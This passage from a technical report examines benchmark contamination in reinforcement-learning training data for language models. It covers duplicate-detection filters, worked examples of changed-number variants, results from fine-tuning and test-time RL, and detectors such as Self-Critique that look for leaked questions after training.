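| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with a 13-gram check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Tools for detecting copied code | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings, threshold 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The team confirmed 1,150 duplicate pairs for CodeForces. The best filter caught 75 of them and all the filters together caught 125, so the filters caught partly different pairs. The code-embedding filter missed 99.8% of the MBPP duplicates, which shows that comparing meaning is not enough if the threshold is unsuitable.

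These miss rates depend heavily on what counts as a duplicate. When Spiesberger and colleagues sorted the CodeForces pairs by type, 63% had different problem statements but could be solved by the same algorithm. The statements can differ as much as in one MBPP match, where the task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the training query asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes a case of the second. No string filter could reasonably find this match, and many developers would not want to remove the training query.

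About 27% of the CodeForces pairs, or some 312, are close restatements, paraphrases or translations, including translations into another programming language. The best filter found at most 24% of this group, and all the filters together found at most 40%. These upper limits assume that every pair the filters removed belonged to the group, and they are not far from the text rule's 30% in Xin's audit. For MBPP, the same calculation gives less than 2%. MBPP tasks are often a single short sentence, which leaves little text to match.

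The sample probably makes string filters look somewhat worse than they are. Olmo 3's developers had already screened part of the data with their own string filter, so some of the easiest duplicates were gone before the search began. Spiesberger and colleagues also had to rebuild the filters from published descriptions, which may leave out details that affect the results.

### How often the judge is wrong

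The judge that identified the duplicates in this test also makes errors. To measure these errors, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 examples by hand and ran the first judge, Gemini 3 Flash, ten times on each pair in their comparison.

The judge identified at least 96% of the pairs that the researchers considered the same task, whether or not the wording was close. It missed more of what the study calls "subset" pairs, in which the test task is a special case or a component of the training task, with miss rates of 30.4% for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of any type of harmless pair.

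The CodeForces miss rate of 30.4% is imprecise because it amounts to seven misses in only 23 subset pairs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eight to one in two. The ten repeated runs show how consistent the judge is but add no new pairs.

Even so, the misses matter for RLVR data because a training problem can leak a test question by containing it as one part, and the judge was least reliable on these leaks. To recognise such a leak, the judge has to work out how the training problem would be solved, which is harder than noticing that two problems have the same meaning. The missed pairs never reach the second judge, so the study's duplicate rates are probably too low.

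### Why the results cannot be combined

The three sets of results can't be meaningfully averaged into one error rate per method because their recall figures have different denominators.

| Study | What counts as a leak | What recall is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Xin | The same problem, or a query that gives away its solution | Leaks among the pairs that the search proposed |
| Nvidia | Any altered copy of a test question, however distorted | The altered copies that Nvidia made |
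| Spiesberger and colleagues | A task that is enough to solve the test task, or supplies its key insight | Duplicates that the search found and the judges accepted |

The two studies use different definitions, so removing a variant with changed numbers, such as the farmer question with 300 apples, would lower a filter's precision in Xin's study but could raise its recall in the study by Spiesberger and colleagues.

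Precision also changes with the share of leaks in the sample, even when the method and the definition stay the same. Spiesberger and colleagues trained small classifiers to imitate their judge. One found 107 of 128 CodeForces duplicates and wrongly flagged three of 384 other pairs. Its precision was 97%, but a quarter of the pairs in that test were duplicates. If only one pair in 100 were a duplicate, the same error rates would give a precision of about 52%. A developer who applies a published filter to cleaner data can expect a larger share of its removals to be false.

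Comparing methods within each study is safer than comparing figures across studies. Text overlap found 30% of the leaks in Xin's held-out pairs and 26% of Nvidia's altered Terminal-Bench tasks, and no single published string filter found more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates. Xin and Nvidia both found far more with an LLM judge. The case for using one is therefore fairly strong, although the exact figures will not carry over to another dataset.

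None of the studies shows how many leaks in a real dataset get past both the search and the judge. One could estimate this by adding reworded and translated test questions to the real training queries, running the whole pipeline with its usual limit on candidates, and counting how many of the added questions remain.

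## Whether reworded and changed-number versions of a test question should be removed

Developers broadly agree that reworded copies of test questions do not belong in training data. They disagree about training queries that need the same reasoning as a test question but have a different answer. Every count of false removals and misses depends on whether a study treats these queries as contamination.

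### Three standards

Xin's standard is whether two problems are the same, so a test question with changed numbers is a legitimate training item, even if the template is identical. Xin's audit uses this standard for all its precision figures.

Nvidia's standard for removal is whether a training question gives the model an unfair advantage on the benchmark. Most changed-number variants fit the label "method leakage" in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, but the pipeline removes them only if the judge model rates their severity as high. The judge prompt describes only the two ends of the severity scale, "harmless to keep" and "must be removed", so whether a typical variant is removed depends on how the judge model interprets the middle of the scale.

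Spiesberger and colleagues instead ask what a model would learn. By their definition, a semantic duplicate can differ from the test question in wording, setting and answer. Two questions can count as duplicates if they share a key insight, but not if they share only a common technique such as dynamic programming.

They applied this standard to real training data mainly through programming tasks, where changed numbers hardly matter because a program has to work for every valid input. A mathematics question usually asks for one value, so extending the standard to mathematics means deciding whether a model that can solve a problem with one set of numbers can also solve it with another.

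### One problem under the three standards

Suppose a benchmark has this problem: "In how many ways can 2×1 dominoes cover a board with 2 rows and 10 columns?" Let *T*(*n*) be the number of ways for *n* columns. Either one upright domino fills the last column, which leaves *n* − 1 columns, or two flat dominoes fill the last two columns, which leaves *n* − 2. Therefore

$$T(n)=T(n-1)+T(n-2).$$

With *T*(1) = 1 and *T*(2) = 2, the values are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and 89, so the answer is 89. The table lists the likely verdicts on four related training queries.

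| Training query | Answer | Xin | Nvidia's judge | Spiesberger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded: "A path is 2 metres wide and 10 metres long. How many patterns can a builder lay with slabs of 2 metres by 1 metre?" | 89 | Contaminated | Paraphrase, removed | Duplicate |
| Larger problem: "Let *T*(*n*) be the number of ways to cover a 2×*n* board with dominoes. Find *T*(1) + *T*(2) + … + *T*(10)." | 231 | Contaminated | Answer leakage, removed | Duplicate |
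| Changed numbers: "In how many ways can dominoes cover a 2×8 board?" | 34 | Legitimate | Method leakage, removed if severe enough | Duplicate |
| New setting: "A girl climbs 9 stairs, one or two at a time. In how many ways can she reach the top?" | 55 | Legitimate | Method leakage or style overlap | Duplicate, if the judge notices the shared recurrence |

The stairs problem has the same recurrence because climbing one stair corresponds to placing an upright domino, and climbing two at once corresponds to placing a pair of flat ones. Pairs of problems like these are common under the widest standard, making up 43% of the MBPP duplicates and 63% of the CodeForces duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues sorted by type. Most of the contest-programming duplicates found under their standard would therefore probably be legitimate under Xin's.

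Even a small change of numbers can affect whether a training query leaks the test answer. If the query asks about a 2×12 board, the answer is 233, but a model that uses the recurrence calculates the test answer, *T*(10) = 89, along the way. A judge could reasonably label this query answer leakage because it contains the test question as a step, whereas the 2×8 version can be solved without calculating *T*(10).

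Other changes make the training problem less useful for the test question. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, had a language model write variants of integrals and found that a small change to a coefficient could make an easy integral much harder. One of their examples starts from

$$\int \frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1}\,dx.$$

The fraction (*x*² + 1)/(*x*⁴ + 2*x*² + 1) has denominator (*x*² + 1)², so it reduces to 1/(*x*² + 1) and its integral is arctan *x* plus a constant. If the coefficient 2 becomes a 3, nothing cancels and the solution needs a different method. A rule that keeps or removes all changed-number variants will therefore mishandle some.

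### Training on half a benchmark

The main evidence for wide removal comes from fine-tuning experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues. They split a benchmark in two, trained a model on duplicates of one half, and graded it on the original questions from both halves and on a related control benchmark. If the score rises on both halves but not on the control, they call the gain shallow generalization, meaning the model has improved at this benchmark but not at the wider skill.

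The model was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote step-by-step solutions for it to imitate. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective (detective stories), the control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge (science questions), and the control for MBPP was HumanEval (Python tasks).

| Benchmark | Score before | Training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Control, before and after |
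|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR | 66.0% | Semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3%, 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | Paraphrases with reordered clues and new categories | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.1%, 50.4% |
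| MBPP | 46.4% | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

The most striking results are on MuSR, where each murder mystery is generated from a tree of facts about two suspects. To make duplicates, the researchers generated new stories from the same tree, or changed some of the facts without changing the culprit. Training on 125 questions raised the score by about 20 points on both halves, and exact copies worked no better than rewritten stories. The model had evidently learned how to solve such mysteries instead of memorizing the culprits.

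Much of this result came from the teacher model, Claude Opus 4.5, which itself scored 91.6% on the mysteries. When a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the solutions, the trained model reached only 81–83%. A model trained with RLVR has no such solutions to imitate.

The equal gain on the other half also complicates the case for removal. The training stories did not duplicate any question in that half, so the model improved on it by practising the same type of problem. A developer who removed every duplicate of a test question but kept other mysteries from the same generator would probably see much the same gain. To prevent it, the developer would have to remove the whole problem type.

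The evidence from ZebraLogic is much weaker. Training on exact copies raised scores on both halves of the benchmark, but paraphrases barely helped, and combining all three changes lowered the score by more than eight points. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the altered puzzles and their solutions differed too much from the test. The "unseen" half was also compromised, because Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data already contained about half of the benchmark.

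Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves of MBPP by 7 to 9 points and on HumanEval by almost 12. The model improved at Python generally, or at least at Python as these two benchmarks test it. The new solutions had an explanatory comment above each line of code, which may have encouraged the model to reason as it wrote. Whatever the reason for the improvement, a filter that removed this data would have discarded useful training examples.

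HumanEval is also the best of the three controls, because it is the only one that closely matches its benchmark. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so that test may be too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge does not test logic puzzles. Because the HumanEval score rose, the evidence that the gains were confined to one benchmark is fairly weak.

### A more realistic dose

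Because only some real training data duplicates test questions, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a natural rate from MBPP. About 40% of the sampled texts in the most similar 0.1% were duplicates, so roughly 4 in 10,000 training examples (0.001 × 0.4) duplicate any given MBPP task. To match this rate, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions, then trained three base models on the mixture for ten passes.

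The next table gives the scores on the 125 MuSR questions that had no duplicates in the training data.

| Base model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores by 10 to 11 points in all three models. On the duplicated questions, the two Qwen models scored 99% and 100% after training on exact copies, which is memorisation, and 74% and 78% after training on semantic duplicates.

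The share of duplicates was realistic for MBPP but may be too high for contest problems. Short Python exercises are common, and the search typically found tens of duplicates per MBPP task but only a few per CodeForces problem. Training also ran for ten passes, which is more than usual for fine-tuning. After five passes, the duplicates had given Olmo 3 no advantage on these questions but had given Qwen3.5 a lead of almost 13 points. Part of Olmo 3's later lead came from a decline in the clean run.

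### Reinforcement learning on variants

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have repeated the half-benchmark design with reinforcement learning, where the results may well differ. *LUMOS* (2026) compares the two methods on mathematics questions seen and unseen in training. At 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned models scored 20.1% on a seen set and at most 18.3% on unseen sets. RLVR models scored 66.6% on the same seen set and 74.3% on unseen GSM8K questions. The sets differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exposure, but it suggests that fine-tuning results may not apply to RLVR.

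The nearest equivalent with reinforcement learning is in *OMEGA* (2025), which generates contest-style problems from 40 programmed templates. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 of these problems, then tested it on new ones. On logic-grid puzzles, its accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 points on new puzzles of the same difficulty and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 points at the same difficulty and 8 points on harder problems.

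The gains were mostly limited to problems from the same templates. Models that had learned two skills separately improved little on problems that combined them. When a problem looked familiar but needed a different approach, accuracy usually stayed near zero, and in one such test, on the rank of a matrix, it fell from 70% to 40%. These results resemble shallow generalization and support the concern that reinforcement learning on variants can raise a benchmark score far more than the wider skill. However, *OMEGA*'s templates allow more variation than a simple change of numbers, because their designers chose parameters that change how the solution proceeds.

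Simonds and Yoshiyama distinguish practice on a type of problem from practice aimed at particular test questions. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a contest in solving integrals. They first trained the model on 9,000 variants of questions from the 2010–2024 exams, and its score on the 2025 exam rose from 50% to 73%.

They then took each 2025 question that the model still failed, generated about 800 variants of it, and trained the model on those for up to 100 steps. The score rose to 90%, a further gain of three or four questions out of 20, with a question counted as solved if the model answered it correctly at any point during training. This still beat giving the model 100 attempts at each question without further training. When the researchers skipped the training on past exams, training on the variants didn't help the model solve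 any of these questions, so variants seem to help most with problems the model can already almost solve.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, used the same idea in AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes computer-checkable proofs. For each difficult test problem, the system generated simplified, generalised and otherwise altered versions and trained on them. With this training, it proved 58.3% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, compared with 43.7% after a long search without it. On problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, the figures were 56.1% and 39.4%.

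Part of that gain may come from extra computation. Training on variants took 500 processor-days per problem, a thousand times as much as the search. An earlier 360-fold increase in search had added 10.5 points on the olympiad problems. If search had kept improving at that rate, the extra computation would account for most of the gain. However, Hubert and colleagues report that training on variants often solved problems that more search could not.

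Both systems were deliberately trained on variants of test problems, far more than an accidental leak would supply. Their results show that reinforcement learning on variants can make a particular test question solvable, but not how much effect two or three stray variants in a training set would have.

### The case for keeping variants

Xin points out that contest mathematics reuses a small number of templates, with new numbers, renamed quantities or reordered constraints. Much of learning mathematics is recognising these templates. A student who works out the domino recurrence on one board and applies it to another has learned what the question was meant to test, and there seems to be little reason to deny a model the same practice.

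Some developers generate variants on purpose. In *Beyond Pass@1* (2025), a model trained by RLVR also wrote new versions of its training problems and learned from them. It averaged 73.8% on nine general and coding benchmarks, compared with 73.0% after standard RLVR and 73.4% before either kind of training. The difference is small, and practice in writing problems may have contributed as much as training on the variants did.

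Wide removal could also discard a substantial share of the training data. If each of the 257 tasks in MBPP's test set had 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples, removing them all would take out up to 10% of the data. The true share would be lower because one example can duplicate several tasks, but MBPP is only one benchmark, and it covers only beginners' exercises. Applying the standard consistently would also remove examples from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, which exist so that models can practise on questions like those in the test.

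A more basic objection is that training is meant to cover common tasks. If a model has practised nearly everything people ask of it, users may not care whether it can also handle something unfamiliar. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid position, but reply that developers who take it should say so, because test scores are traditionally interpreted on the assumption that training and test data are strictly separate. They also doubt that even perfect coverage of known tasks would be equivalent to handling new ones.

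### What a score means under each standard

If a developer removes reworded versions of test questions but keeps changed-number versions, the score estimates how well the model handles new questions of the kinds it has practised. Users often want to know this. The score is weaker evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar problems. A high AIME score, for example, may partly reflect practice with the contest's recurring templates.

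Spiesberger and colleagues' standard is that the score should show how well a model solves problems whose solutions it did not learn from its training data. This is a stronger claim and much harder to support, because a search finds only some of the duplicates, and the MuSR results suggest that practice on similar problems raises the score even without a duplicate of the question.

Nvidia's severity rule removes some variants of a test question and keeps others. Readers would need the labels and severities of the variants that stayed in the training data to know what the model had practised.

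Whether to remove variants can reasonably depend on the benchmark. Removing every variant of a routine GSM8K word problem would discard ordinary training material for little benefit, since the model can learn the same steps from many other problems. On an AIME benchmark, each question makes up a much larger share of the score, and some depend on one unusual idea. Removing the few queries that share that idea discards very little training data, and the Integration Bee results give some reason to think that removing them matters.

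Developers can also check for shallow gains without deciding which variants to remove. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a control benchmark from the same field, one on which the model scores well above chance. For a contest benchmark, the control could be problems written after the training data was collected, provided they are not built from the same few templates.

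## What leaked training questions do to mathematics scores

How far a leak raises a benchmark score depends on how many of the test questions leaked and how much better the model does on them. If *f* is the leaked share of the test, the reported accuracy is

$$a_{\text{reported}}=(1-f)\,a_{\text{clean}}+f\,a_{\text{leaked}},$$

and it exceeds the accuracy on the clean questions by

$$a_{\text{reported}}-a_{\text{clean}}=f\,(a_{\text{leaked}}-a_{\text{clean}}).$$

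Nvidia found matches for about a quarter of MATH-500 in its training data before cleaning it. Suppose a quarter of the benchmark leaks, and a model solves 80% of the clean problems and 95% of the leaked ones. Its reported accuracy is then 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 95 = 83.75%, which is 3.75 points too high. An error that large matters when comparing training datasets. When Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on six cleaned datasets, the best and worst averages were only 4.6 points apart.

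On a benchmark made up of one year's AIME questions, a leaked question adds 3.3 points to a model's score if the model goes from never solving it to always solving it, and 1.7 points if the model goes from solving it in half of its attempts to always solving it.

The formula measures the effect of the leak only if the leaked questions are as hard as the others. Suppose the leaked quarter of MATH-500 was easier, and without the leak the model would have solved 90% of it and scored 82.5% overall. The reported score is still 83.75%, so the leak added only 1.25 points.

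Developers can estimate the effect of leaked questions by rescoring the benchmark without the flagged ones. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on a training method for long reasoning problems, did this for three MATH-500 questions that shared a sequence of eight tokens with its training data. The score fell from 81.2% to 81.0%. Removing three of 500 questions can lower such a score by only about 0.1 points, even if the model solved all three, so rounding explains part of the drop. The matches were also stock mathematical phrases, not leaks.

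### Small shares of the training data

The *f* in the formula is a share of the test, and it can be large even when leaked questions make up a tiny share of the training data. Fifteen questions are half of an AIME benchmark but 0.03% of a set of 46,000 training queries. A quarter of MATH-500 is 125 questions, or 0.7% of a set the size of DAPO-Math-17k.

The judge rule in Xin's audit removed 1,314 training items. That is only 0.079% of the training data, but it is a large number compared with the 1,949 questions in the six benchmarks. Many of the removed items are copies of the same few questions in different datasets, so these counts don't mean that two-thirds of the test questions leaked. Assessing the effect on scores requires the number of distinct test questions matched in each benchmark.

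### Rewarding a model on test questions

To test leak detectors, Tao and colleagues trained models on half of the questions from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 and kept the other half out. They report only how well the detectors worked, not the models' accuracy on each half, which would have shown how much the leak raised scores.

The largest measured gains come from a method that trains on test questions deliberately. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on a benchmark's questions without the answers. The program replaces the reference answer with a vote:

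1. The model writes 64 answers to a test question.
2. The program takes the most common final result as the correct one.
3. It keeps 32 of the answers and gives each a reward of 1 if it agrees with the vote and 0 otherwise.
4. It adjusts the model to make the rewarded answers more probable, then moves on. On the next pass, the adjusted model votes again.

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark and then graded it on the same questions.

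| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH-500, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9%, 40.2% | 46.7%, 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9%, 23.3% | 60.5%, 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9%, 24.0% | 55.8%, 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6%, 10.0% | 48.6%, 63.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9%, 46.7% | 82.3%, 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7%, 69.2% | 89.6%, 90.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8%, 0% | 40.8%, 51.0% |

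Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 27.3 points on AIME 2024, or about eight of the 30 questions. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct could solve almost none of the AIME problems and learned nothing from them. This fits the rule that reinforcement learning helps only with questions the model can sometimes solve.

Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers, a run they call "RL (leakage)". Accuracy followed almost the same curve as with the votes, so for this model and benchmark, the correct answers added little to the gain from training on the questions. A leaked question can therefore raise a score even if its reference answer is not in the training data.

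### How a wrong vote can still give useful rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote gave the right answer to only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This is because a wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the voted answer, even if the voted answer is also wrong.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 3, and the model's eight attempts give 2, 2, 2, 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The most common answer, 2, wins the vote, so those three attempts wrongly receive a reward of 1. The other five correctly receive 0, so five of the eight rewards are right. When the wrong answers are more scattered, fewer of them match a wrong vote. On AIME 2024, the untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its attempts.

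Training on majority-vote answers can also do harm. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a smaller Qwen model, as it trained on AMC problems, stopped solving some that it could solve at the start. The paper attributes this to repeated rewards for a wrong majority answer. A leaked question with a correct reference answer does not carry this risk, so on hard questions a leak may well raise scores more than voting does.

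### How much of the gain is inflation

The gains in the table are much larger than an ordinary leak would produce, partly because the models were trained so intensively. Zuo and colleagues trained for 80 episodes on AIME 2024. If an episode is one pass over the questions, the model wrote 5,120 answers to each question and trained on 2,560 of those answers. In Huang and colleagues' runs on 17,000 queries, each query received about 30 graded attempts.

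When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, much of the improvement carried over to the others. They also found that training on unlabelled test questions gave results comparable to those of models trained by reinforcement learning on large labelled datasets. Ordinary training on clean questions might therefore have produced much of the same gain.

Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, a surprisingly small difference. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. The untrained model's answers may often have run on until they hit the limit, and almost any reinforcement learning would tend to correct that. The pretraining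 data may also have included MATH-500 problems, which would make them easier to learn.

A developer could separate general improvement from the effect of leaked questions by training on a random half of a benchmark and comparing accuracy on the two halves. General improvement would raise accuracy on both halves, while the leak would raise it further on the trained half. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a case study of this kind in *From Representation to Readout*, with some evaluation questions in the RLVR data and others held out. They found that the model came to behave differently on the questions it had trained on.

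The accidental leak in Olmo 3's training data allows a rough upper limit on how much that leak raised scores. The model's ZebraLogic score rose by 4.5 points during reinforcement learning on data that contained copies of about half the puzzles. If the leak caused the entire rise, accuracy on the leaked half rose by only about 9 points (4.5/0.495). If copies of more than half the puzzles leaked, the figure would be lower.

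### Training with and without the leaked items

Few studies have trained on the same reinforcement-learning dataset with and without its leaked items. Kocyigit compared clean and contaminated models but put the leaked items in the pretraining data. Huang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 base model on DeepScaleR and DAPO, with and without the leaked items. Each cell in the table gives the score with those items, then without them. The average covers seven benchmarks and excludes MATH-500.

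| Model size and dataset | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, DeepScaleR | 58.7%, 58.1% | 6.3%, 6.3% | 4.3%, 7.6% | 14.1%, 14.7% |
| 1.7B, DAPO | 59.7%, 58.5% | 5.3%, 7.0% | 5.0%, 5.9% | 14.6%, 15.0% |
| 8B, DeepScaleR | 73.0%, 75.9% | 16.9%, 23.4% | 14.2%, 17.1% | 24.4%, 26.1% |
| 8B, DAPO | 79.4%, 77.7% | 28.1%, 28.4% | 21.7%, 22.7% | 29.4%, 29.6% |

All four averages rose, by between 0.2 and 1.7 points, after the leaked questions were removed. They should have fallen if the leaks had inflated the scores. Huang and colleagues suggest that the averages rose because the leaked questions were noisy or too hard to learn from. This is plausible for olympiad problems that the model never solves, because they take up places in the training batches and the model learns nothing from them.

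The choice of benchmarks is another possible reason. Huang and colleagues did not test their models on Omni-MATH or HARP, which some datasets include outright, so the experiment could not detect score inflation where it was likely to be greatest.

Chance may also explain much of the pattern. Huang and colleagues' two AIME 2025 scores for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned DAPO set differ by 1.2 points, which is more than the 1.0 points that removing the leaks appeared to add.

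Only the MATH-500 scores mostly moved in the expected direction, falling by 0.6 to 1.7 points in three of the four comparisons. A small leak could explain these drops, but the score rose by 2.9 points in the fourth comparison. Huang and colleagues also used MATH-500 to choose which version of each model to keep, which tends to raise its scores. Separate scores for the matched and unmatched test questions would have been more informative, because a leak should mainly affect the matched ones.

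*Olmo 3* reports a similar comparison in midtraining, using 100 billion tokens of data before and after decontamination. Scores fell substantially on some benchmarks, including two reading tests and a mathematics test, but did not change on others. In one comparison, the whole of GSM8K had leaked, but the model trained on the contaminated data did no better on it. The paper also warns that a lower score after decontamination does not necessarily mean that the model had memorised answers, because decontamination can also remove useful training examples. It removed more than 60,000 training examples for the reading test DROP alone.

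### Looking for a leak after training

Someone who has only the finished model cannot search its training queries but can run a membership test, which gives each question a score intended to be higher if the model trained on it. Researchers usually grade such tests by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen leaked question scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

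Older tests for contamination rely on likelihood. Perplexity, for example, measures how improbable a text is under a model, on average, so a very low value suggests that the model was trained on that text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) leaves little evidence of this kind because it doesn't train the model on written solutions.

Applying the same tests to the model's own answers does not solve the problem, because reinforcement learning makes a model more certain of its answers in general, including answers to questions it has never seen. High certainty therefore doesn't distinguish a leaked question from a clean one. Dai and colleagues found the same in their case study, where the model's behaviour on leaked questions changed but likelihood tests did not become correspondingly better at identifying them.

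### Self-Critique

Tao and colleagues' method, Self-Critique, measures how firmly a model sticks to one line of reasoning. It uses entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v),$$

where the sum runs over every token *v* that could come next at position *t*. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is only 0.06.

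1. *First answer.* The model answers the question, always choosing its most probable next token. The program records the entropy at every token, which gives a list *E*₁.
2. *Second answer.* The program shows the model the question again, together with its first answer. It tells the model that this answer may or may not be correct and asks for a different line of reasoning. The entropies of the new answer form a list *E*₂.
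3. *Comparison.* The program adds zeros to the shorter list until the lengths match, calculates the cosine similarity, and multiplies it by the ratio of the original lengths:

$$\text{score}=\cos(E_1,E_2)\times\frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)}.$$

Short lists show how the score works, though real answers have hundreds of tokens. Suppose the first answer's tokens have entropies (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8). If the second answer has (0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9), entropy is high at the same positions, and the score is 0.99. If the second has (0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), the cosine similarity is 0.24 and the length ratio is 4/5, which multiply to a score of 0.19. The higher score suggests a leak, because the model followed much the same path even when asked for a different one.

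The method needs the first answer. When Tao and colleagues left it out and asked only for an unconventional solution, the AUC fell almost to chance. Five rewordings of the instruction made little difference. The method also requires token probabilities, although those of the three most probable tokens at each position are nearly enough.

### How well it works on RL-MIA

To test the method, Tao and colleagues built RL-MIA, a collection of training runs with known leaks. Besides the AIME questions, it includes two kinds of generated logic puzzles: Knights and Knaves (about people who always lie or always tell the truth) and SAT (about whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). Because the puzzles are new, the models can't have seen them in pretraining.

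The perplexity column is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Leaked and clean questions | Times each leaked question appears | Perplexity AUC | Self-Critique AUC, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Self-Critique AUC, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15 and 15 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| AIME 2025 | 15 and 15 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Knights and Knaves | 50 and 50 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
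| SAT | 50 and 50 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Self-Critique averaged 0.70 on the Qwen model and 0.64 on the DeepSeek model, while the best older detector averaged 0.59 and 0.54. Self-Critique also worked about equally well with three reinforcement-learning algorithms.

These results show that leaks in RLVR data have a detectable effect, but the method is too weak to determine whether a particular question leaked. At an AUC of 0.72, a clean question scores higher than a leaked one more than a quarter of the time. With 15 questions in each group, the AUC has a margin of error of nearly ±0.2. Tao and colleagues report an F1 of 0.69 for the Qwen model on AIME 2024, but flagging all 30 questions as leaked would give 0.67.

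Leaks in pretraining can make leaks in RLVR data harder to detect. Tao and colleagues put half of GSM8K's test questions into the RLVR training data of a small Qwen model that had probably seen some of them already, and Self-Critique detected the added questions with an AUC of only 0.59. When they used a likelihood test to select the 30% of questions with the weakest signs of earlier exposure, the AUC was 0.74, and for the 10% with the weakest signs it was 0.88. A random 10% of the questions gave only 0.54, so the smaller sample does not explain the improvement.

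Gwak and colleagues tested Self-Critique on three released models whose RLVR data is public. Its AUC was 0.70 for Eurus-2-7B-PRIME but 0.44 for LIMR and 0.42 for an Olmo model, both worse than guessing. Their own detector, which needs access to the model's internal layers, scored 0.63, 0.80 and 0.54 on the same models, respectively.

The leaked questions in their test were olympiad problems from each model's training data, while the clean ones all came from AIME 2026, so a detector could score well just by distinguishing the two sources. That might explain why plain perplexity reached 0.73 on LIMR. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem for AIME by drawing both groups from the same exam.

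Other detectors also compare how a model behaves on different questions. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples several answers to one question and counts the edits needed to turn each answer into the one most similar to it. Very similar answers suggest that the question leaked into the training data. The method needs no token probabilities, so it can test a model that returns only text.

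*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) instead compares the model with the version from before reinforcement learning. It measures how much the model's success on a question has changed and how much its way of answering has changed. Detection is weaker on questions the earlier version already did well on, but this matters less because a leak can add little to the score on those questions.

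### What CoDeC measures

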